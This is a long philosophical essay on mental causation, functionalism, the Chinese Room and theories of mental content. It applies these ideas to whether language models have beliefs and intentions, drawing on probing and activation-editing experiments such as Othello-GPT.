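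Suppose a monkey has the intention, with exact pattern N as its base, and reaches for the fruit. It would not have reached without the intention. If N had been absent, the monkey would probably have had a slightly different pattern that was also a base for the same intention, and it would still have reached. The intention therefore meets both conditions, while N fails the second even though it was enough to produce the movement, so in this case the mental cause excludes the physical one.

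This result depends on the facts of the case. If trainers had taught Sophie to peck only at scarlet, scarlet rather than red would make the difference. Similarly, if the monkey would have reached only with exact pattern N, its intention would not make the difference. List and Menzies conclude that exclusion does not hold for causation in general and that investigators have to check whether it holds in each system.

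Kim objects that difference-making is too weak, and that mental causation requires a cause that actually produces its effect. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what "producing" adds. Sufficiency can't be enough, since a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but doesn't cause it. A version of Kim's worry still remains. Perhaps the monkey's reach depends on its intention only because the intention depends on neurons that produce the reach by themselves, which would make the intention what the Stanford entry calls a freeloader.

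Another problem is that if the intention excludes the neural pattern as a cause, the movement seems to lack a physical cause, contrary to Completeness. *Contrastive mental causation* is a proposed solution. It makes causal claims relative to the alternatives being compared, so both the intention and its neural base can count as causes. With this change, difference-making seems to suit questions about deception, because asking whether Steffi misled Paul on purpose is partly asking whether she would have said the same thing without the intention.

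### Would biology and geology lose their causes too?

The exclusion argument applies to large-scale physical causes as well as mental ones. If a neural state excludes a belief from causing behaviour, then the motions of molecules seem to exclude an earthquake from ever knocking down a house. The molecules' own causal powers might in turn drain away to smaller particles. Block points out that physicists have not established whether matter has a bottom level, and he imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using this in an argument. The lawyer argues that if there is no bottom level, every cause drains away and nothing causes anything, so it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Block thinks we should reject this argument, along with the principle that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at another.

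Kim answered that a large object's physical properties have powers that its parts lack. No part of a one-kilogram vase has a mass of one kilogram, and the falling vase can do things that none of its molecules could do alone. He called the property of having certain parts in a certain arrangement a micro-based property. Because this property is identical to the arrangement, there is only one cause. On this account, earthquakes can still cause things, and so can beliefs if his reduction works for them.

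Block replies that the identity fails if the same property can have several compositions, as rigidity and temperature seem to. *Kim's toppling house of cards* reports a related objection by Paul Noordhof, that the arrangement of the parts would exclude the micro-based property just as a neural state supposedly excludes a belief. Kim defended his position against Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003). Giving up the exclusion argument seems more reasonable than denying that temperature causes anything. Doing so would still leave unexplained how mental properties cause things, which some philosophers think was always the real problem.

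### Downward causation

Downward causation occurs when a property of a whole affects things at a lower level, as when a belief changes the state of someone's neurons. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry compared consciousness to a rolling wheel, which carries its molecules along. Critics suspect this reasoning is circular, because the wheel's motion depends on the motion of those same molecules.

In his 1999 paper, Kim argues that a whole's effect on its own parts is circular only if cause and effect are simultaneous. If a whole has an emergent property at noon partly because one of its parts is in a certain state then, that property can't also be what puts the part into that state at that moment. Kim reasons that a thing must have a property before it can exercise the powers that come with it. But the whole could affect the part's state a second later, just as a bird in flight carries its own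 tail to a new place.

The Game of Life has the same structure. A glider at step 0 cannot be the reason its own cells are alive at step 0, but it can be a reason a certain cell is alive at step 4. The exclusion argument then applies again, because the cells at step 0 and the rules already determine step 4. A weak emergentist can reply that the glider is just those cells in that arrangement. A strong emergentist cannot say the same about consciousness, which is why Kim thought emergentists could neither accept downward causation nor do without it. In *Emergence and Reflexive Downward*, Symons replies to Kim by characterising emergent properties through the effects a structure has on the causal powers of its parts.

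### "It was only matrix multiplication"

A language model computes its output largely by multiplying lists of activations by matrices (tables of numbers) that contain its weights. If a chatbot tells Paul there is no talk on Friday, a sceptic may say that it cannot have intended to fool him because it was only multiplying matrices. On this view, the multiplication was enough to produce the answer, so an intention played no part in causing it.

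This repeats the exclusion argument, which applies equally to neurons. Ions crossing the membranes of Steffi's neurons were enough to move her lips, so by the same reasoning she intended nothing either. Matrix multiplication also has a lower level beneath it. Chips multiply by switching voltages, and different chips can do the same multiplication with different circuits. If lower-level causes always excluded higher-level ones, the multiplication would have no effects either.

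The sceptic may instead mean that nothing in the chatbot is organised in the way an intention requires. That may be true, but then the dispute is about whether the chatbot has an intention at all, and the exclusion argument has no bearing on that.

Some replies to Kim don't work for computers. Rejecting Completeness looks hopeless, because engineers design chips so that the physics of their circuits determines the result of each operation, and an emergent force that changed a result would look like a hardware fault. An identity theory that equates belief with a kind of neural state doesn't work either, since it would rule out beliefs in any system without neurons. Kim's functional reduction does apply to computers. He thought that engineers had arguably already built robots and other computer-driven devices that could process information, draw inferences and use the results to guide behaviour.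 On his view, though, the word "belief" would refer to one property in a chatbot and a different property in a person.

The replies from Yablo, Shoemaker and Wilson carry over to machines if belief can have a silicon basis as well as a neural one. They would not support the case for machine beliefs causing behaviour if belief required consciousness and consciousness were strongly emergent. Epiphenomenalism also carries over, but it gives the sceptic no reason to treat machines differently from people, because neither Steffi's intentions nor the chatbot's would cause anything.

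The difference-making account of causation is the easiest to apply to chatbots. A chatbot would probably have given the same answer on another chip, so the exact voltages did not make the difference. Researchers can also edit a model's activations to test whether its answer depends on some internal state. The state passes List and Menzies's test if the answer would have changed without it but stayed the same if its numerical form had been slightly different. Showing that the state was an intention would still require a theory of intention.

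A state could also cause behaviour without its content, or what it is about, contributing to the effect. A vending machine accepts a quarter because of its physical features, not because the US Mint made it, and would accept a good enough counterfeit. If the content of a brain state or an activation depends partly on its history or surroundings, that content could be as irrelevant to its effects as the quarter's origin is to whether the machine accepts it. The machine is still reliable because almost everything with those physical features is a real quarter, and some philosophers think that physical features inside the head can stand in for content in a similar way.

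## Mental states defined by what they do, and the Chinese Room

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares mental states to doorstops. A wooden wedge, a brick and a heavy book can all be doorstops, because a doorstop is anything that holds a door open, whatever it is made of. If belief works the same way, a machine could have beliefs in the same sense that people do, provided some of its states played the right roles.

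### Multiple realisation and machine tables

The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed functionalism in the 1960s as an alternative to the identity theory, which makes it hard to explain how an octopus and a person could both feel pain. Putnam thought it far more likely that different physical states play the role of pain in different species, an idea philosophers call multiple realisation.

His first version of the theory, machine functionalism, borrowed the machine table from the theory of computation. The table lists the machine's output and next state for each combination of state and input. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest version identifies mental states with the states in such a table. The table describes inputs and outputs without mental words and defines each state by its place in the table.

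Here is a table for an imaginary creature with only two possible attitudes, the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry:

| State | Rain in view | Skin gets cold | Goes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neither attitude) | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 | No cover |
| 2 (belief only) | Stays in 2 | Moves to 4 | No cover |
| 3 (desire only) | Moves to 4 | Stays in 3 | No cover |
| 4 (both) | Stays in 4 | Stays in 4 | Puts up a cover |

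The words in brackets are labels for the reader and don't affect how the table works. The creature is always in exactly one of the four states, which is a weakness of this approach. A creature in state 2 and a creature in state 4 both believe that it is raining, but they are in different states. Real people have thousands of beliefs at once, so no single state in a table like this would correspond to any one belief.

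### Lewis's method

David Lewis found a way to define each attitude separately while still defining them all together. His method starts by collecting things that everyone knows about mental states. For the imaginary creature, these might be:

- Rain in view causes it to believe that it is raining.
- Cold skin causes it to want to stay dry.
- If it believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, it puts up a cover when it goes outside.
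- If it has only one of these attitudes, it does not.

The next step is to replace the mental terms with variables:

*There are states x and y such that rain in view causes x, cold skin causes y, x and y together cause their owner to put up a cover when it goes outside, and neither does so alone.*

To believe that it is raining is then to be in the state that plays the role of *x*, and to want to stay dry is to be in the state that plays the role of *y*. Each definition mentions the other state's role, but neither is circular, because the sentence no longer contains any mental words.

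Lewis's method solves a problem that defeated the behaviourists, who tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it disposes someone to produce. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes the standard objection, which comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if she realises what it is and has no stronger desire, such as not wanting to owe anyone a favour. The desire has no characteristic behaviour of its own, but Lewis's method can still define it by what it does in combination with other states.

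A person putting up an umbrella could satisfy the toy definition, but so could a convertible car. Suppose a rain detector turns on one switch, a thermometer turns on another, and the car raises its roof on leaving the garage only if both switches are on. By this definition, the car believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the study of the mind starts from facts such as humans having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so any theory that denies these facts is false.

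Functionalists can reply that the toy definition is much too short. People who believe that it is raining also expect the streets to be wet, don't bother watering the garden, and change their minds if they find out that the water came from a sprinkler. The car's switch does none of this, so a fuller definition would exclude it. But a definition that required all these links would also exclude young children and dogs. Lewis required only that a creature's states come close enough to fitting the definition, and it is not obvious how close they must come. This matters for language models, whose states might have many of belief's links to other beliefs but few of its links to sight and touch.

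### Does a rock have the right organisation?

Functionalism would be useless if every object had every possible organisation. By 1988 Putnam had turned against his own theory, and he offered a proof of something close to this. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it in detail. (A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, like the table above.) The proof has four steps:

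1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice.
2. Divide this period into seven one-minute stages, *s*₁ to *s*₇.
3. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and so goes through the sequence ABABABA.
4. Count the rock as being in A during *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇, and in B during *s*₂, *s*₄ and *s*₆.

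The rock then goes through ABABABA, and the same method works for any other sequence. If having a mind only required going through the right sequence of states, the rock would have one. Searle later argued similarly that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, points out that such claims would give humans and rocks the same functional organisation.

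Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a single run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to B whenever it was in A, even if conditions around it had been slightly different. The same would have to hold for every rule in the table, including rules that are never used. Putnam's trick could match the rock's stages to states 1, 2 and 4 of the rain table, but the rock would have gone through the same stages if there had been no rain in view.

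This condition is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers proves that an object implements every automaton that has no inputs if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock reliably runs through a series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since a mind has to be able to respond to things in more than one way.

Adding inputs helps, but another problem arises if the object keeps a record of them. For example, one machine might output zero for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as implementing the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime. In general, any two systems with the same behaviour would count as having the same organisation, so functionalism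 would reduce to behaviourism.

Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about internal structure. The automaton's states must have parts, each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. For example, state 4 could have one part for the belief and another for the desire, so that either could change without the other. A rock does not have the structure of a complex automaton of this kind, and very few physical systems do.

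Tim Maudlin raised a doubt about relying on what a system would have done with other inputs. Blocking a connection that a brain isn't using at that moment changes how the brain would have responded to other inputs, but it is hard to believe that this could change what the person is experiencing. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also challenges Chalmers on this point. The worry is more serious for consciousness than for belief, because on the difference-making account of causation, whether a belief causes an action already depends on what would have happened without the belief.

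### Block's look-up table

Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject with no intelligence at all. He was trying to refute the common view that anything able to hold such a conversation must be intelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so his argument bears on belief too.

Only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and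 so on. The machine would never give a foolish reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the list.

Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. One grandmaster opens, and from then on Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Jones seems brilliant until people find out how he does it. If Block is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

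Not everyone accepts this. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that such a machine could think. He holds that our beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of belief. In his view, what is primarily responsible is the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so a look-up table that reproduced this dependence for a whole human body would have a human's beliefs.

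David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the table's entries never change, only which one is active, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help produce later ones. Pelczar replies that the active entry does depend on what has happened before. He adds that he would still have a mind even if a demon had written down all his possible responses before he was born.

That may show that nothing is wrong with having responses written down in advance. But the table still lacks a kind of state that Lewis's definition requires. In a person, hearing about rain on the radio and seeing it through the window lead to the same belief, which can combine with many different desires. The table has a separate entry for each possible history of the conversation, and no single state plays this role across them. So functionalists can agree with Block that the machine has no beliefs, as long as they require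 the right links between internal states as well as the right outputs.

Nobody could build the machine. If the person typing chose from just 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model manages long conversations with far fewer weights than there are sequences, so it can't be looking up complete conversations. Millière and Buckner give two further reasons for denying that models are look-up tables. Models can memorise only a limited amount, and although they memorise some of their training text word for word, they also produce text that does not appear in it.

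A model could still be a subtler kind of mimic. Some sceptics think models succeed mainly on problems similar to their training examples, and point to cases where a superficial change of wording makes a model fail. Millière and Buckner recommend testing this for each ability, using new problems and experiments on the model's internal mechanisms.

### The Chinese Room

Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger that arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't include this detail.

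Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He uses a rule book in English to choose which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, and the rules identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". He becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and both sets of answers seem equally good to the people outside, even though he understands the English questions and sees the Chinese ones only as squiggles.

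The rule book could equally contain the weights of a modern language model and instructions for multiplying and adding them. Working out a single reply by hand would take far longer than a lifetime, but the argument would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises its narrow version as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
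2. Searle could run this program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a broader argument, in which "syntax" means the form of symbols and "semantics" means their meaning:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
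4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

### Could something other than Searle understand?

Few critics deny that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese, though some suggest that he might understand it unconsciously. The systems reply is that he is only one part of the system, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes. He does the job of a computer's processor, and the reply doesn't require the processor to understand Chinese by itself. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly point out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

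Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

But something in Searle's head might understand Chinese without being Searle. David Cole imagines someone asking the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would seem to express somebody else's memories and opinions, and would not give Searle's height or breakfast. So if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, it is a different mind from Searle's. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

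Searle considered a version of this idea and objected that the only reason to believe in a second understander was that the answers were good, which was the kind of evidence his story was meant to discredit. He added that a stomach also turns inputs into outputs and can be described as running some program, so by the same reasoning stomachs would understand too.

The narrow argument seems to fail, because Searle's not understanding Chinese doesn't show that nothing else understands it. But he is right that good answers alone don't establish understanding, since Block's table would give good answers too. A functionalist needs to show that the program's internal states are related to one another in the way a Chinese speaker's are. This requirement also rules out understanding in the stomach, which presumably has no such states.

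The broader argument doesn't depend on who is in the room. Its weak point is the step from programs to computers. A program printed in a book is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical object whose states cause other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chalmers parodied the argument by replacing programs with recipes. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

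Searle argued that the only causal power a program guarantees is the power to produce its own next state. Any other causal power depends on the hardware, and the same program could run on water pipes. Functionalists can accept this and still say that the right pattern of states producing other states is most of what understanding requires, while Searle thinks that pattern is no part of what it requires.

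### Adding a body or a simulated brain

According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. People know what hamburgers are partly because they have seen and eaten them. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for hamburgers might come to mean hamburgers. Defenders of this reply concede that syntax alone is not enough for meaning and propose that causal connections to the world supply what is missing.

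Searle welcomes the concession but thinks the addition makes no difference. He imagines himself in a room inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its legs. He doesn't know this, so for him there are only more squiggles to sort. Jerry Fodor objected that a causal connection running through a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind, and that its failure would not show that every causal connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Theories of how physical states come to be about things are attempts to identify it.

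The brain-simulator reply changes the program instead. Suppose the program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to explain why she does. Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. He imagines opening and closing valves, following the rules, until Chinese answers come out. He finds it absurd that he and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He argues that, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, copying the pattern of neuron firings doesn't reproduce the brain's power to produce mental states.

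That comparison assumes understanding is like rain. But it might be more like calculation, and a simulated calculator gives real answers. The Churchlands also distrust Searle's sense of what is absurd. They imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but at far too low a frequency for anyone to see. Similarly, a roomful of pipes may be too slow and strange for anyone to recognise understanding in it.

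Another thought experiment replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would go on talking exactly as before. To bring out how odd Searle's position is, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that it implies she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words. Searle would have to say when that happened, or at least explain why neither she nor anyone else would notice.

Ned Block had used a similar example against functionalism itself. He imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in a pattern that matched the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in pain. He mainly asked whether the nation would feel anything, and many people who think it wouldn't can still accept that a system organised this way could have beliefs.

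Searle allowed that nonhuman and even nonliving things could have minds. He held that brains are machines that think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. But he required a thinking system to have the same causal powers as a brain, whatever it is made of. Critics reply that he never identified these powers. If they consist in how neurons affect one another, a computer might have them. If they are chemical, someone has to explain why belief depends on chemistry the way digestion does.

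### Original and derived aboutness

Searle distinguishes two kinds of aboutness. The words "no talk on Friday" on a noticeboard are about Friday only because people use and interpret them that way, so their aboutness is derived. A person's thought that there is no talk on Friday doesn't need a reader to give it a meaning, so its aboutness is original. Searle holds that computers, like noticeboards, have only derived aboutness. A computer can print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals", but only the user takes the symbol to stand for a number.

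If this is right, a chatbot that tells Paul there is no talk on Friday has no belief about Friday, and the meaning of its sentence comes entirely from Paul and other speakers of English. The chatbot might mislead him, as an out-of-date noticeboard might, but it would not be deceiving him.

Daniel Dennett denies that any aboutness is original. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, we attribute beliefs to people, animals and even ourselves because doing so helps us predict behaviour, and these attributions don't describe any further intrinsic property. On this view, people are no different from computers in this respect. Dennett's wider theory of belief is based on this way of predicting behaviour. He also accuses Searle of confusing having meaningful states with being conscious of their meaning.

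One can reject Searle's conclusion without going as far as Dennett. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing because of how the camera produced it, even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows somebody else. This suggests that aboutness can come from causes rather than interpreters. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, suggests that aboutness might come from learning. When an engineer decides that a string of bits will mean "load address 3 into registry 6", the meaning comes from the engineer. But no engineer assigns meanings to most of a language model's internal states, which develop during training. If training shapes a state because it tracks something, the state might be about that thing even if nobody decided that it should be.

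### What a functionalist must find out about an AI system

Functionalists claim only that a system has a belief if it has a state with the right role. Whether a particular AI system has such a state is a separate, empirical question.

Behavioural tests are of limited help with this. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychologists' ideas of intelligence and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that psychologists can rely on such tests with children and crows because they know much about how brains evolved and how similar they are. Without that background, a good score might come from a very different process. He recommends looking at the processes themselves.

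A functionalist investigating the chatbot would first have to decide which links are essential to believing that there is a talk on Friday, whether any of them require a body, and how detailed the role should be. A language model might have something that fits the role if it includes only how beliefs, desires and actions affect one another, but almost certainly not if it includes how individual neurons do.

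She could then look for a single internal state that the chatbot enters whether it reads about the talk in a calendar or in an email. The same state should lead the chatbot to book a room if its task is to prepare for the talk, and to warn someone who has arranged a meeting at the same time. It should disappear if the speaker cancels. If the chatbot still tells Paul that there is no talk, she would need to find a second state that plays the role of an intention to keep him away.

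## How a physical state comes to be about something

Suppose an investigator finds that a chatbot goes into a certain internal state whenever it reads that there is a talk on Friday. She still needs a theory of content to explain what makes this state about the talk, rather than about the word "talk" or about nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such a theory should explain why the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms forming and not about pigs flying.

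A naturalistic theory of content tries to explain how a physical state comes to be about something, using only relations that have no meaning of their own, such as causation and natural selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that it would be circular to explain content by appealing to states that already have it.

### Information

When a fly passes a frog, a pattern of activity in the frog's brain triggers its tongue. The frog also snaps at bees and other small dark things. If the pattern represents a fly, as seems natural to think, those snaps are mistakes. A theory of content should settle whether they are.

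Fred Dretske's theory (1981) starts from the fact that smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition:

*A state carries the information that p if and only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of p given that state is 1.*

Many philosophers find a probability of 1 too strict. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which comes in degrees:

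*I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)*

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, measured here in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If a fly is present half the time, the uncertainty about flies is 1 bit. If the frog's brain state is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fly, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about flies.

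A physical state carries information about many things it does not represent, so information alone is not enough to give it content. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink.

Error is harder to explain. Anything that can represent the world correctly can also misrepresent it, but on Dretske's definition a state can't carry the information that there is a fly unless there is one. Saying that a state represents whatever reliably causes it doesn't solve the problem. Bees also reliably cause the frog's state, so its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog would be right when it snapped at a bee. Any other mistake would likewise become a correct representation of something broader. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

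Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If that was flies, the state can later occur without a fly and be false. But if a bee had flown past during the learning period, it would have triggered the state too, so it is hard to see why the state ever carried information about flies in particular.

### Causal dependence

Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Roughly:

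*A concept C represents Os if Os cause C as a matter of law, and anything else that causes C does so only because Os do.*

Someone who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra may think "zebra". The mule causes this thought only because zebras do, but zebras would still cause it if painted mules fooled nobody. Because the dependence is one-way, the thought is about zebras, and the person looking at the mule is wrong.

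The theory works less well for the frog. Flies trigger its tongue because they are small, dark and moving. If small, dark, moving things stopped triggering it, flies would stop too. The theory therefore seems to imply that the state represents small, dark, moving things, and that a frog makes no mistake when it swallows a lead pellet. Some philosophers accept this. Others think the state must misrepresent the pellet, because the state helps the frog to feed.

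### Functions and history

Teleosemanticists, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, explain error by what a state is for. A heart that stops pumping has failed, because hearts are for pumping blood. Similarly:

*A state represents the condition that it has the function of carrying information about.*

On the standard view, a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection or learning preserved it. If a frog's ancestors survived because a certain brain state signaled the presence of flies, that state represents flies. When a bee triggers the state, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly, even if every bee triggers it.

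But biologists can describe the same evolutionary history in several ways. They can say that the ancestral state helped frogs catch flies, catch food, or respond to small, dark, moving things that were usually food. Neander chooses the last description for toads, because their perceptual system has the function of responding to those visible features. Millikan focuses on food, because the rest of the animal needs it for the response to succeed. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that functions are too indefinite to settle what a state represents.

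Another objection is about creatures with no history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes the standard example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson forms by coincidence. Swampman would talk just as Davidson does, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped any of his states. If content requires such a history, his thoughts are about nothing.

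Many philosophers consider this absurd. Millikan, Neander and David Papineau accept it. They reply that a theory of content should explain how content works in actual creatures, and that intuitions about an imaginary one are poor evidence against such a theory. On their view, content depends on history, just as a perfect copy of an El Greco is not an El Greco because he did not paint it. If learning can create functions, Swampman might soon acquire some thoughts with content by learning which of his responses succeed.

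### Structural likeness

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its symbols match the distances between real places. The philosopher Nicholas Shea applies this idea to states inside a system:

*A set of states represents a domain if the relations among the states mirror the relations among things in the domain, and the system's success depends on this match.*

The requirement about success exists because likeness is easy to find. With enough ingenuity, someone could match the cracks in a ceiling to the streets of Toronto, but nobody uses the cracks to find their way. Even a useful structure may fit more than one domain. A pattern of distances could match a set of towns or a set of musical notes, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone does not determine which domain a state is about. Shea therefore combines likeness with function.

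Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested in 2022 whether GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, had structure of this kind. They gave it examples pairing the names of reddish colours with their RGB values (the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen). GPT-3 could then predict the values for blues such as navy, although the examples included no blues. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the colour space, so that every name had a new value but the relations among the colours stayed the same. It could not have memorised the new pairings from the web, so it seems to have used the relations among the colours.

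### Conceptual role

Ned Block's conceptual role semantics (1986) extends functionalism to content:

*A concept has its content because of the inferences it takes part in, and the way it mediates between perception and action.*

Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its content from its connections to other concepts. This suits concepts with no obvious object, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", which could not have got their content through causal contact with one. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can learn these conceptual roles from text, because people's writing reflects how their concepts are connected.

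One problem is holism. If every inference contributes to a concept's content, learning one new fact about flies changes what "fly" means, and no two people share the concept. A second problem is that many networks of concepts can be internally consistent, but only some fit the actual world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that at least some concepts need a more direct connection to things. Block's original theory included such a connection through perception and action, but text-only models have little of either. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it.

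### Turning the theories into experiments

Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories have converged on two main conditions. A state must carry information about a feature (the information condition), and the system must use this information to guide what it does (the use condition). Researchers can test both in a language model. Grammatical number is a good example, because English verbs have to agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model has to ignore the singular noun next to the verb. The tests go as follows:

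1. Collect many sentences and label each subject singular or plural.
2. Record the model's activations at one layer as it reads the sentences.
3. Train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the label from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences.
4. Edit the activations to remove the information about number, leaving other information alone, and see whether the model now gets verbs wrong.
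5. Find a sentence where the unedited model made a mistake, such as "The key to the cabinets are". Check whether the probe reads "plural".
6. If it does, edit the activation until the probe reads "singular", and see whether the model now writes "is".

Step 3 tests the information condition, but it is weak evidence by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does, under the mild assumption that each sentence produces different activations. Processing can't add information about the sentence, and the assumption ensures that none is lost. A powerful enough probe could then compute the property from the activations, even if the model never computed it.

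Step 4 tests the use condition. Karim Lasri and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and found that erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at verb agreement. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a version that changes the information instead of erasing it. After "I ate these", a model should prefer "apples" to "apple". If editing the state for "these" from plural to singular reverses this preference, the model was using that state.

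Steps 5 and 6 test for misrepresentation. If correcting the state also corrects the verb, the model probably chose the wrong verb because it represented the subject's number incorrectly. If the probe had already read "singular", the error would have occurred later in the processing.

Researchers disagree about whether a state must be capable of error to count as a representation. Jacqueline Harding included this requirement in her 2023 criteria for language models, arguing that misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman leaves it out because behaviour also depends on how a system uses its representations. For example, someone who holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost.

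The experiments do not remove the need for a theory of content. They can show that changing an activation changes the verb the model predicts, but calling the original activation wrong assumes that it was supposed to track whether the subject is singular or plural. This assumption is fairly safe for grammar, since training rewards a model for predicting the right verb.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

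Othello has far too many positions for the model to have memorised them all. The researchers also trained a model without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. To rule out that the probes were computing the board from the list of moves, the researchers edited the activations. When they changed a square from black to white inside the model, its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model had not been trained on any game that led to such a board, so it must have been using its internal record of the squares.

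Two groups reported in 2024 that the model had no single consistent method for working out the board. One described a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict and that the model adds together to reach a generally reliable answer. The editing results still stand, but these findings suggest that the model represents individual squares without having a coherent grasp of the game. There is also no evidence that it uses its record of the board to plan several moves ahead.

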